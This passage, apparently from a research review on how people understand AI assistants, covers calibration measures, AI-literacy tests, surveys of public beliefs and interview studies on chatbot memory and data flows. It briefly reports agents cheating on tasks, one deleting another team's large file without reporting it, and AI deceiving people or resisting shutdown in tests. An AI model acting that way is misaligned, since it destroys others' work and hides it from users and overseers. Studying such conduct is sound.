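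Zero bias can be misleading for one person too. An assistant might succeed on 95% of type A tasks, such as summarising an email, and 45% of type B tasks, such as reconciling two spreadsheets. If a user meets both types equally often, the assistant succeeds on 70% of their tasks. A user who predicts 70% for every task therefore has zero bias but doesn't know which half of the work needs checking.

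Calibration error doesn't expose this problem. To calculate it, the researcher groups together all tasks for which the user gave the same or a similar forecast, and compares the average forecast in each group with the success rate in that group:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*f*ₖ − *s*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of tasks in group *k*, *N* the total number of tasks, *f*ₖ the average forecast in the group and *s*ₖ the share of the group's tasks on which the assistant succeeded. For the user who always says 70%, all tasks fall into one group. The average forecast and the success rate are both 70%, so the calibration error is zero.

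Discrimination is the ability to tell tasks the assistant will probably complete from those it will probably fail. A simple measure is the average forecast for the easy type minus the average for the hard type. In the example, the true gap is 50 points and the user's is zero. When tasks don't fall into neat types, researchers can instead compare random pairs of one success and one failure and measure how often the success received the higher forecast, counting ties as half. The user who always says 70% scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. A user who correctly predicts 95% for the easy type and 45% for the hard type scores about 0.8, short of a perfect 1 because knowing the success rate for a type of task doesn't reveal which individual attempts will fail.

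The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination in a single number. For each task, the researcher subtracts the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the forecast and squares the difference, then averages the squares across all tasks. Lower scores are better. The table gives the long-run scores of four users of this assistant.

| Forecast for A and B | Bias (points) | Calibration error (points) | Forecast gap, A minus B (points) | Brier score |
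|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 95% and 45% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.148 |
| 100% and 50% | +5 | 5 | 50 | 0.150 |
| 45% and 95% | 0 | 50 | −50 | 0.398 |

The user who says 100% and 50% overestimates the assistant on both types, but has a much better Brier score than the unbiased user who says 70% for everything. The user in the last row has the two types reversed, and still has no bias.

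A user who fails to discriminate between task types, and forecasts 70% success on all of them, can check some tasks too much and others too little. Suppose a check takes 5 dollars' worth of time and always catches an error, and a missed error costs 25 dollars. The user expects 30% of results to be wrong, and so expects to lose 7.50 dollars on each unchecked result and checks everything. Only 5% of type A results are wrong, so each check on them prevents an average loss of 1.25 dollars and wastes 3.75. If a missed error costs 15 dollars instead, the same user expects to lose 4.50 dollars on each unchecked result and checks nothing. Since 55% of type B results are wrong, skipping a check on one saves 5 dollars but loses 8.25 on average.

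All these scores depend on how well the researcher knows the assistant's true success rate. If an assistant that succeeds 70% of the time attempts 20 tasks, its observed success rate will typically differ from the true rate by about 10 percentage points by chance. A user with perfect beliefs could then appear to have a bias of 10 points. Using more tasks, or running the assistant several times on each, reduces this error.

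### Self-rated and tested knowledge

Asking people how well they understand AI is much easier than testing them. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 review by Lintner that found 13 AI-literacy instruments based on self-report and only three based on performance. The paper's own Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test is a performance test for students, with 20 multiple-choice questions on understanding generative AI, applying it, evaluating and creating with it, and its ethics. The researchers chose the questions with the help of experts and 200 students, then analysed the answers of another 355.

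Their analysis used a model in which a person of ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates people who are above that level from people below it. When *a* is 1, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly and someone one unit below has a 27% chance. When *a* is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the question says much more about who understands. The test as a whole had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80. Alpha measures how consistently the questions rank people, and test designers generally regard 0.80 as good.

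A test can be consistent without measuring anything useful, so Jin and colleagues also gave 83 students tasks to complete with a chatbot. Test scores predicted the students' performance better than self-reported measures did, including their self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT. This is a good reason to prefer tests to self-ratings. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) used the test instead of a confidence scale because the test assesses demonstrated knowledge and judgement, and corrected the scores for guessing.

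Generative AI literacy tests measure general knowledge, so they are useful in a study of mental models mainly as a control, to see whether people who misjudge their assistant also know little about AI in general.

Hoffman and colleagues' scale for satisfaction with explanations illustrates why users' reports of their own understanding need a separate test. Users rate statements such as "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". The scale had high internal consistency (alpha of 0.86), and eight volunteers rated good explanations 42.75 on average and bad ones 30. The bad explanations contained some false statements, but they were also sparse and included irrelevant details, so the result doesn't show that users would give a low rating to a false explanation that was fluent and detailed, as a chatbot's would likely be.

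People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, in which participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

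If the same holds for AI assistants, people's ratings of how well they understand how an assistant works will be more inflated than their ratings of how well they understand how to use it. Question wording can make this worse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions or for a mechanism. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants the steps, not an explanation of radio waves. People may therefore rate their structural model (how the system works) highly because their functional model (how to use it) is good. A survey can reduce the confusion by asking about the two models separately, for example "How well could you explain how to make the agent edit a file?" and "How well could you explain where a file's contents go when the agent reads it?"

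Assistants may also encourage the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know what they could easily find out from a search engine or an AI. A user may feel that being able to ask Claude how Claude Code treats .env files is as good as knowing, but Claude gave The Register the wrong answer to that question.

Studies that compare self-ratings with test scores often find that the lowest scorers overrate themselves most. Some of these people scored low through bad luck on the day, which did not affect their self-ratings, so they look more overconfident than they are. Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern this explains. They can remove most of the bias by testing people twice, using one test to select the low scorers and the other to measure their overconfidence.

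### The answer-key problem

The correct answer to a question about an AI assistant depends on the product, the model, the version, the user's settings and the date. By contrast, a car's cruise control works in much the same way from year to year, so an expert can write an answer key for it once.

One test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows that how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks varies widely by model. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without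 reporting it.

The survey question "How often do AI agents cheat on the tasks people give them?" therefore has no correct answer. Naming the company isn't enough, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. A user who answers "about one time in ten" is nearly right about Neon but far too optimistic about Flash. The question also needs to specify the task. Gray Swan's rates are averages over its own scenarios, and an agent used only to tidy a calendar may cheat more or less often. To score that user's belief fairly, a researcher would need to test the agent on calendar tasks.

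Answer keys also go out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tripling every six. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled human, and most of its tasks involve software. Suppose a researcher writes an answer key in January that says agents usually fail at 20-hour programming jobs, and publishes the survey in July. By then the best agents may usually succeed. If so, the researcher would score up-to-date respondents as overestimating AI, and those relying on January's information as correct.

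Product updates, like the one that changed how Cursor treats .env files, can also make an answer key wrong overnight. Researchers can ask about one named product and record the version, settings and date with every response. They can have participants open their own assistant's settings page during the study, then mark the answers against the system each participant uses. They can also test each answer shortly before the survey opens and again after it closes, and drop any question whose answer has changed. Where the truth depends on a setting, researchers should include "it depends on the settings" as an option and count it as correct. These precautions take work and make results from different studies harder to pool, but without them researchers can't tell whether the user or the key is wrong.

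### A specimen questionnaire for Claude Code

The eight statements below ask about access, memory, autonomy and failure modes in Claude Code with its default permission settings. Participants answer "true", "false" or "don't know". The answer key is based on published tests and reports because a maker's documentation can differ from what its product does, as Cursor's did on ignored files. Anyone who uses the key should check it against Anthropic's current documentation and the installed version.

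| Topic | Statement | Key | Basis for the key | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Claude Code can't read a file that is listed in .gitignore. | False | The Register's test with sample secrets | Underestimates access |
| Access | When Claude Code reads a file on my computer, the contents are sent to a server. | True | Eve's account of where the model runs | Underestimates where data goes |
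| Memory | An instruction I type at the start of a long session will stay available to Claude Code until the session ends. | False | Zhong and colleagues' reports of agents losing instructions; confirm in a long session | Overestimates memory |
| Memory | If I start a new session in the same folder, Claude Code has nothing from earlier sessions. | Set by test | Give it a fact, start a new session and ask for the fact, with the memory settings recorded | Depends on the result |
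| Autonomy | Claude Code asks me before it changes a file in the project folder. | True | Zhong and colleagues' comparison of default rules | Overestimates autonomy |
| Autonomy | Claude Code opens files outside the project folder without asking me. | False | The same comparison | Overestimates autonomy |
| Failure modes | If Claude tells me how to block it from a file, I can rely on the method. | False | The Register's test of .claudeignore | Overestimates reliability |
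| Failure modes | Claude Code may read a file even if the project's instruction file forbids it. | True | Eve's report of a colleague's experience | Overestimates reliability |

The two statements on autonomy concern the agent's built-in file tools, because terminal commands follow separate rules. With two options per statement, the score corrected for guessing is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, and "don't know" counts as zero. The total doesn't show whether users overestimate or underestimate the agent, so a researcher should also count each kind of mistake separately for each topic.

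Two statements per topic are enough to compare groups, such as new and experienced users, but too few to judge one person, because someone who guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. For a firmer result, the researcher can turn the first statement into a prediction test. The researcher gives participants a folder with fake secrets in a Git-ignored file, asks how likely Claude Code is to open that file during a particular task, and then runs the task.

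## What surveys show about public beliefs

Surveys can show how common a belief is, because pollsters ask thousands of people the same questions. They can also show how accurate the belief is, but only if the question has right and wrong answers, as "How does a chatbot come up with its answers?" does. "How much have you heard about chatbots?" measures familiarity, and "What do you fear most about AI?" measures opinion.

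Some of the largest recent surveys asked for opinions. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears, and found that 64% feared people would lose their jobs to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, also focuses on attitudes. Surveys of this kind, even very large ones, provide little evidence of how accurate people's beliefs are. Two smaller surveys of Americans, both from the second half of 2025, did include questions with correct answers.

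### How people think a chatbot answers a question

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. The two organisations' analysis dealt with attitudes, but they released the full dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) uses it to analyse four questions that test knowledge.

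Most people knew what a chatbot is for. Given four options, 86% chose "write and answer questions with text" over playing video games, controlling robots or managing spreadsheets. Far fewer knew what happens when a chatbot replies. The last column of the table is an inference from each answer, not a survey result.

| What the AI does when it responds | Share | What someone who believes this might expect |
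|---|---|---|
| Guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned (correct) | 28% | Fluent answers that may be false |
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | An answer that is either on file or missing |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Failure on any unusual request |
| Passes the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% | A stranger reading every message |

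Some respondents probably guessed. Random guesses would fall equally on all four answers, so the share who chose the least popular answer, the human writer, limits how many could have guessed. If all 6% who chose it were guessing, another 6% guessed each of the other answers. That would leave 39% who believed the database answer, 15% who believed the script answer and 22% who knew the correct answer. Random guessing therefore can't explain most of the support for the database, although some people who had never thought about the question may have picked the option that sounded most like a computer.

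Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct this belief. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose the correct answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. This makes sense, because a reply looks the same on the screen whether the software found it or composed it, and the chatbot works the same way whatever its user believes.

Frequent users and college graduates did better on the question about how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% chose the answer that Mishra counts as most accurate, that the AI "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles". A third thought that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. This last answer is partly right, because after a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on example answers, many of which people wrote for that purpose. A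 respondent who knew about this stage could therefore have chosen that answer and been marked wrong.

The pollsters also asked about hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that an AI makes up. About half (51%) chose the right meaning. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind", and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, but the question largely tests vocabulary. Someone who has never heard the term may still have caught ChatGPT inventing a court case. Knowing the term also doesn't show that a person knows how often AI makes things up.

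Users did slightly worse than non-users on this question, at 49% against 52%. Mishra calls that surprising, but the gap is too small to interpret because the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample and at least twice that for a difference between two groups within it.

Mishra also suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but a false structural model doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Kieras and Bovair's participants operated their panel better after learning a fictional story about a starship. Someone who thinks a chatbot uses a database full of mistakes has as much reason to check its answers as someone who knows it predicts words. To find out whether the database belief leads to bad decisions, pollsters would have to ask the same respondents how often they expect a chatbot to be wrong and what a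 wrong answer would look like.

### When an assistant does look things up

ChatGPT could already search the web when the Searchlight Institute ran its survey, so "looks it up" was partly true. When an assistant searches, its software sends a query to a search engine and passes the results to the model, which writes an answer based on them. The assistant looks up source material rather than the answer itself, so the model may still omit an important qualification, blend two pages that disagree, or attribute a claim to a page that doesn't contain it.

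Many people now see AI answers mainly as summaries at the top of search results. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% of US adults said in February 2026 that they read these summaries, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Someone who pictures such a summary and chooses "looks up the exact answer in a database" is right that the system searches for information, but misses that it then generates the text. "Guessing what words should come next" is now incomplete too, because it leaves out the search.

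The word "exact" still makes the database answer wrong, and it is the part that matters most for whether people check answers. People who think the software copied an answer from a reliable record have little reason to open the link beside it. A better survey question might ask, "If a chatbot gives a link with its answer, can the answer include something that the linked page does not?" The correct reply is yes, whatever the product or its settings. To test knowledge of the mechanism itself, a pollster could ask about one named assistant with web search turned off.

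### A quiz on what AI can already do

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a survey that tested whether people know what AI can already do. The firm that ran it questioned 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). For each of 16 abilities, respondents said whether AI already had it, would have it within 2–3 years, 4–9 years, or ten or more years, or would never have it. They could also say they weren't sure.

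Bryson Gillette placed the 24% of respondents who got 12 or more of the 16 items right in a high-knowledge group, the 61% who got 8 to 11 in a moderate group, and the 15% who got 7 or fewer in a low group. If respondents had guessed at random whether AI could do each item yet, about 4% would have reached the high group, 56% the moderate group and 40% the low group. They therefore knew more than random guessing would explain. But guessing gets 8 items right on average, so someone in the moderate group may know very little.

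The total score also doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI. Suppose AI already had half of the 16 abilities. Someone who answered "already can" every time would score 8, and so would someone who answered "never" every time. The quiz would place both in the moderate group, despite their opposite mistakes.

The results for particular abilities are more useful. Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and products and translate correctly, and that it can't experience genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that AI can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. According to the answer key, AI already had both abilities, so people who got them wrong either underestimated AI or weren't sure.

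The answer key reflects the judgement of the pollster and its sponsor, and some of its answers are more certain than others. Anyone can confirm that AI can translate, but whether it can deceive depends on what "deceive" means. A respondent who thinks deception requires an intention to mislead might answer "never" while knowing that chatbots state falsehoods convincingly. "Can" is also ambiguous. An AI system may have resisted shutdown in a laboratory test but be unlikely to do so on somebody's laptop, and users need to know how likely such behaviour is when deciding how closely to watch an agent. Philosophers also disagree about how anyone could establish that a machine has genuine emotions.

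The answer most likely to be out of date is the one about whether AI can run a successful company. At the rate of progress that METR estimated, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about fifteenfold in the 14 months after the survey. Running a company involves much more than software tasks, but anyone reusing the quiz would need to look for new evidence. Since AI rarely loses an ability, an outdated answer key makes overestimation look more common than it is, and underestimation less common.

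### Why self-described experts resembled low scorers

People with high scores were more cautious about advanced AI. Of these, 72% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. The Future of Life Institute says that people who know more about AI tend to demand tighter safeguards, and it interprets the survey as a mandate for strong, independent oversight.

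Yet people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert answered more like the low scorers. Both groups supported regulation but were more open than others to letting technology companies decide. Among the self-described experts, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of the low scorers. Thirty-six percent of the self-described experts and 31% of the low scorers expected something to prevent superhuman AI, compared with 15% of the high scorers.

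Bryson Gillette doesn't explain the resemblance. Many self-described experts may have overrated themselves, as people do when they rate how well they understand a zipper. The quiz scores give this some support, because they were only loosely related to self-ratings. Among high scorers, 35% rated themselves as having "working knowledge," compared with 31% of moderate scorers and 24% of low scorers. Age may also contribute. Younger adults were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge, and low scorers were younger than average, while 47% of high scorers were 55 or older.

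Some respondents may also have agreed with statements regardless of content. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some must have supported both. Respondents who click "yes" without reading are likely to claim expertise, endorse contradictory policies and do badly in a quiz.

The choice of questions may also partly explain the link between knowledge and caution. Deception and resistance to shutdown are dangers as well as abilities, and someone who already worries about AI will more readily believe it can do such things. Worried people would then score higher and also want more regulation. An engineer who isn't worried about AI might lose marks on the same questions for defining deception strictly. Researchers with the raw data could test this by recalculating the scores without the dangerous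 abilities. If high scorers were still more cautious, the link would be more convincing, although it could still be due to age or education.

### Familiarity and confidence

Familiarity with AI has grown quickly. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same February survey of 5,119 US adults that asked about AI summaries. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. For chatbots, it rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44%. These figures measure exposure, so someone who has read ten articles about AI taking people's jobs could count as having heard a lot about AI without knowing whether ChatGPT keeps notes on its users.

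In the same survey, 18% of all adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 22% were somewhat confident, 8% had little or no confidence, and 51% did not use chatbots. Among users alone, nearly four in ten were extremely or very confident, and more than eight in ten were at least somewhat confident. Gottfried and colleagues report no test of knowledge, so the results do not show how much of this confidence is justified.

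Comparing the 44% who have heard a lot about chatbots with the 28% who knew how one produces a reply does not show that Americans feel better informed than they are. Different people answered the two surveys, six months apart, and the questions concern different things. Confidence in using a chatbot is confidence in a functional model (how to use it), whereas the question about how a chatbot replies tests a structural model (how it works). To detect unjustified confidence, pollsters would have to ask the same people how confident they are and then test them on something they need to know as users, such as whether a chatbot's references can be false. People who were both confident and wrong about this would be the least likely to check the references.

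*What do Americans think AI is?* reports which technology first came to people's minds, not whether they could define AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 3% mentioned search engines. When a survey asks whether "AI" in general can deceive people, one respondent may therefore be thinking of ChatGPT while another thinks of *The Terminator*.

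People may not count all the AI they use. If 51% of adults don't use chatbots and 60% read AI summaries in search results, at least one adult in ten reads the summaries without using a chatbot. A survey that tests only chatbot users will miss these people, who also have to decide whether an AI's answer needs checking.

### Comparing the public with Anthropic's staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the public's expectations with those of people who build AI. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August 2026, and Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its own staff from 9 to 12 August. Park (2026) describes the method in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed summary in Korean. Respondents considered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said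 when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. They were asked to judge only what was technically possible, regardless of whether companies would use AI that way.

The public and the staff had similar views of what AI can do now but very different views of the future. Among the public, 39% thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was possible, compared with 91% of the staff. Morning Consult repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, and 44% thought such a discovery was possible.

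The agreement between the public and the staff about what AI can do now doesn't show that the public is right, because nobody in the study tested whether AI could do the eight tasks. Even if the staff were right on average, many people in both groups could be wrong when the percentages match. For example, if 70% of each group say that AI can already do a certain task, then 30% of each group are wrong if it can, and 70% are wrong if it can't.

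Staff may also have different systems in mind. They build and use the most advanced AI every day, and may know much more about what it does for programmers than about what a free chatbot does for people in other jobs, such as florists. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. Some staff may be too optimistic about a product their employer sells, or about their own work.

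The method may have made the public look more like the staff than it is. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public said they didn't know, and the analysis left them out. Staff had no such option but could skip a question. If 15% of the public answered "don't know" when asked about a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who expected one would be 33% of everyone asked. In a study of mental models, "don't know" answers are part of the result. The public sample also came from an opt-in online panel, so it left out adults who don't use the internet, who probably know less about AI than most.

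Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2030, although the optimists would be proved right early if AI reached the levels they predicted before then. The forecasts also depend heavily on the question asked. US workers expected AI to be able to do an average of 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the public expected generative AI to assist with only 10% of US work hours by 2030, while experts expected 80%. In both cases, the public appears more cautious than the experts.

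In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey, 49% of the public thought that expert-level AI would arrive within two years. The pollsters had just told respondents that such AI could, among other things, carry out original research from start to finish without human guidance, and that several large companies were working on it. This introduction may have made it seem closer. Forecasts are also a poor guide to what people believe about today's assistants. Someone can expect expert-level AI within two years and still think that ChatGPT forgets everything when they close the window.

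### Which way the public is wrong

People most clearly underestimate AI's abilities when they might prefer it not to have them. More than half of Americans did not recognise that AI can deceive people, and even more did not recognise that it can resist being shut down. The 21% who think a chatbot follows a script also underestimate it, which could stop them from trying it on an unusual problem.

People are most likely to overestimate AI's reliability. Those who think a chatbot looks up exact answers may expect it to be right whenever it replies. They can easily also underestimate its ability to deceive, and both mistakes make a false answer harder to suspect. Underestimating what AI can do may therefore lead someone to trust it more, so researchers can't tell whether people are too trusting just by adding up the abilities they credit AI with.

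The size of these errors is much less certain than their direction. None of these surveys reports how often people expect an assistant to fail at a given task, so their results can't be compared with actual failure rates. The surveys also don't show how people behave, since a respondent who chose the database may check every figure before using it, while one who chose word prediction may check nothing.

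The two knowledge tests covered only Americans. Anthropic has collected views from many other countries, but from volunteers. *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on conversations about hopes and fears between an AI interviewer and Claude users in 159 countries. Park reports that 23,075 people from 146 countries took a short version of the expectations survey on Anthropic's website within 48 hours of its launch. Neither study can show how many people in Brazil or India think a chatbot looks up its answers. To find out, pollsters would have to do more than translate the American questions. The hallucination question, for example, depends on an English word with a misleading literal meaning, and the equivalent term in another language might be clearer or more confusing.

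The surveys' published knowledge questions leave out most of what the user of an agent needs to know, such as which files it can read, what it remembers from last week, and whether it asks before sending an email. The item on resisting shutdown comes closest, but it concerns AI in general. Sacher and colleagues did ask about autonomy, as one of several inputs to a forecast of economic growth.

Beliefs about agents would be hard to measure in a general survey, even with the right questions. If 5% of adults used a coding agent, a sample of 2,000 would include about 100 of them, and percentages for that group would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If 25 of the 100 used Cursor, the margin for Cursor users would be about 20 points. Since the correct answers differ between products, pollsters would do better to recruit users of one product directly. Beliefs about chatbot memory are easier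 to survey because about half of US adults use chatbots. The same sample would include about 1,000 chatbot users, and pollsters could ask them questions such as "Can ChatGPT use something you told it in an earlier chat?", as long as they also recorded which assistant each person used and whether its memory was on.

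## What interviews and observed sessions show about memory, access and autonomy

Interviews and observed sessions can show, on a small scale, what users believe about a particular agent. General surveys reach too few users of any one agent to do this. If someone says that ChatGPT forgets what they tell it, an interviewer can ask when it forgets. A researcher who watches people use an agent can see what they do when it surprises them.

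A study of about 20 people is good at finding out which misconceptions exist. If a share *p* of users hold a belief and a researcher interviews *n* users at random, the chance of meeting the belief at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 18 interviews, a belief held by one user in ten has an 85% chance of coming up at least once, and a belief held by one in fifty has about a 30% chance. But so few interviews give a poor estimate of how common a belief is. If four of 21 people hold it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 42%. That range assumes random selection, but researchers usually recruit whoever is available, such as students or colleagues.

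### How assistants remember

A language model does not change when someone chats with it. It seems to remember earlier messages in a conversation because the software around it sends them again with each new one. Developers call everything the model receives its context. Zhang and colleagues explain that early systems sent the whole history, but performance fell as conversations grew longer. Developers therefore began to summarise the history or pick out the relevant parts.

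Carrying information from one conversation to the next takes a separate memory feature. The kind that Zhang and colleagues studied uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches stored text and gives it to the model along with the user's question. For example:

1. In March, a user who is planning a dinner mentions that they are allergic to peanuts.
2. The system picks out this detail and saves a short note, "allergic to peanuts", in a store linked to the user's profile.
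3. In June, the user opens a new conversation and asks for a biscuit recipe.
4. The software finds the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context.
5. The model writes a recipe without peanuts, just as it might if the user had typed the allergy again.

Some products also search old conversations directly, and many let users view the notes, delete them or turn the feature off.

Memory is separate from training, in which the provider uses many people's conversations to adjust the model itself. Deleting the peanut note therefore doesn't remove the March conversation from any training data, and opting out of training doesn't delete the note.

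### What users think memory is

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 27 in Chinese over video, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. Most participants were students or graduates in fields such as engineering and design. They described memory in four different ways.

| Account | What it gets right | What it gets wrong or leaves out | Likely effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
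| A buffer that lasts for one conversation | The context belongs to one conversation | Saved notes carry over to others | Opens a new chat to clear a bad instruction, and may share secrets that they expect to vanish |
| Part of the training data | A provider may train on chats | The memory feature keeps its notes outside the model | Fears that private material will reach strangers, and withholds it |
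| Active processing | The system selects and summarises | Some versions describe only the context, or mix in training | Worries about what the assistant infers |
| Admitted ignorance | Contains no false belief | Gives no idea of what carries over | Can't give informed consent or choose suitable precautions |

Some of these effects are Zhang and colleagues' inferences, including the idea that people who believe in the buffer share more secrets.

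A participant who worked in software engineering came closest to the truth, suggesting that the model would "extract what points it needs to remember" and put them in a separate memory. Another pictured memory as "the stacking of text content", which describes the context fairly well but not saved notes. A participant whose field included AI research had never used the memory feature, and another was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory at all. The participants were well educated and used several chatbots, so many less experienced users probably lack a clear picture too.

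Some of the answers that looked like mistakes may have been correct. Participants also used other assistants, such as Kimi and Doubao, and anyone describing an assistant without a memory feature would be right to call its memory a buffer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants mixed up different types of memory during the interviews.

Everyday use can also seem to confirm a false belief. One participant complained that the assistant "seemed to always remember my first requirement" and kept rewriting code to fit it. The participant solved this by starting a completely new environment. If the requirement was only in the context, this worked for the reason the buffer account gives. Someone could clear a chat this way many times with success, then find that it doesn't work when the system has saved the instruction as a note.

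Evidence against the belief is easier to miss. A participant who thought memory lasted only within one chat window also said that old questions about combustion later turned up in unrelated coursework. This could have happened within one long chat, or the questions could have come from a saved note that the participant didn't recognise as one.

ChatGPT's design made such notes hard to recognise. According to one participant, it notified users when it had updated its memory but "won't tell you which memory was used". In the peanut example, the user would see ChatGPT save the note in March but would not see it use the note in June. The same participant had turned the memory feature on but had never opened the page for managing saved memories.

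Many participants took precautions that would help under any of the four accounts. One was happy for an assistant to remember coding formats and the main points of textbooks, but not ID or bank card numbers. Another erased identifying details before sharing text. These habits protect sensitive details from being either remembered or used for training. They also force users to repeat information, which participants hoped to avoid by using memory. One valued not having to enter everything again while working on a large assignment.

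Deletion is harder to judge. One participant could delete a memory in the app but doubted that this removed it from the company's database. Neither users nor researchers can check this from the screen, so the correct answer would have to come from the company's records or an audit.

### Where users think their data go

Booking a hotel through a chatbot can send a person's name, travel dates and card number to several companies. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to start booking a New York hotel with Google's Gemini and again with ChatGPT. Participants used a shared account and made-up personal details, then drew where they thought the data went. Gemini searched through Google Hotels, and ChatGPT searched through Expedia's plugin, an add-on that lets a chatbot use another company's service.

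The drawings gave the chatbot one of four roles. Wang and colleagues call the last of these an "agent", meaning a go-between.

| Role of the chatbot | Route of the data | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | User, chatbot, parent company, booking service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | User, chatbot and parent company as one, sometimes a booking service | 4 | 0 |
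| Go-between | User, chatbot, booking service | 9 | 21 |

None of the 21 participants included OpenAI in their account of ChatGPT, although OpenAI runs the service and receives what users type. Wang and colleagues judge all four mental models incomplete or inaccurate. They suggest that the Expedia icon helped participants see where the search was sent. Gemini displayed an icon too, for Google Hotels, but most participants either didn't notice it or thought of it as part of Google.

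A missing company, like a missing arrow, is hard to interpret. One participant explicitly treated Google and Gemini as a single entity, and others may have used "ChatGPT" to mean both the company and the product without saying so. A follow-up question such as "Who owns the computer that ChatGPT runs on?" would distinguish people who had merged the two from those who had forgotten that a company was involved.

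Participants worried much more about Gemini than about ChatGPT. In the table of individual answers, 20 of the 21 had privacy concerns about Gemini, though the figure in the text is 14 of 15. Only five had concerns about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues link this difference to people's simpler picture of ChatGPT, but their data don't show that the picture caused it. Everyone drew ChatGPT as a go-between, whether or not they worried about it, and eight of the nine who drew Gemini that way still had concerns about it.

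The two bookings also differed in ways that could affect how much people worried. ChatGPT gave participants a link to finish booking on Expedia, a site that many already knew. Six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive. Google's reputation also mattered. Among participants who saw Gemini and Google as one, a man refused to share payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while a woman was fairly comfortable sharing them because she already knew the company.

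Some participants may have overestimated what a chatbot collects. One thought it would gather the websites she visited, what she watched on her smart TV and maybe what she ate. A chatbot doesn't need any of this to book a hotel, but its maker may hold some of it from other products. To score her belief, a researcher would have to ask separately what the chatbot can read and what the company already has.

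*Chatbot Experience*, based on interviews in two countries by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found that chatbot users expressed concern about privacy and surveillance, but their behaviour did not strongly reflect it.

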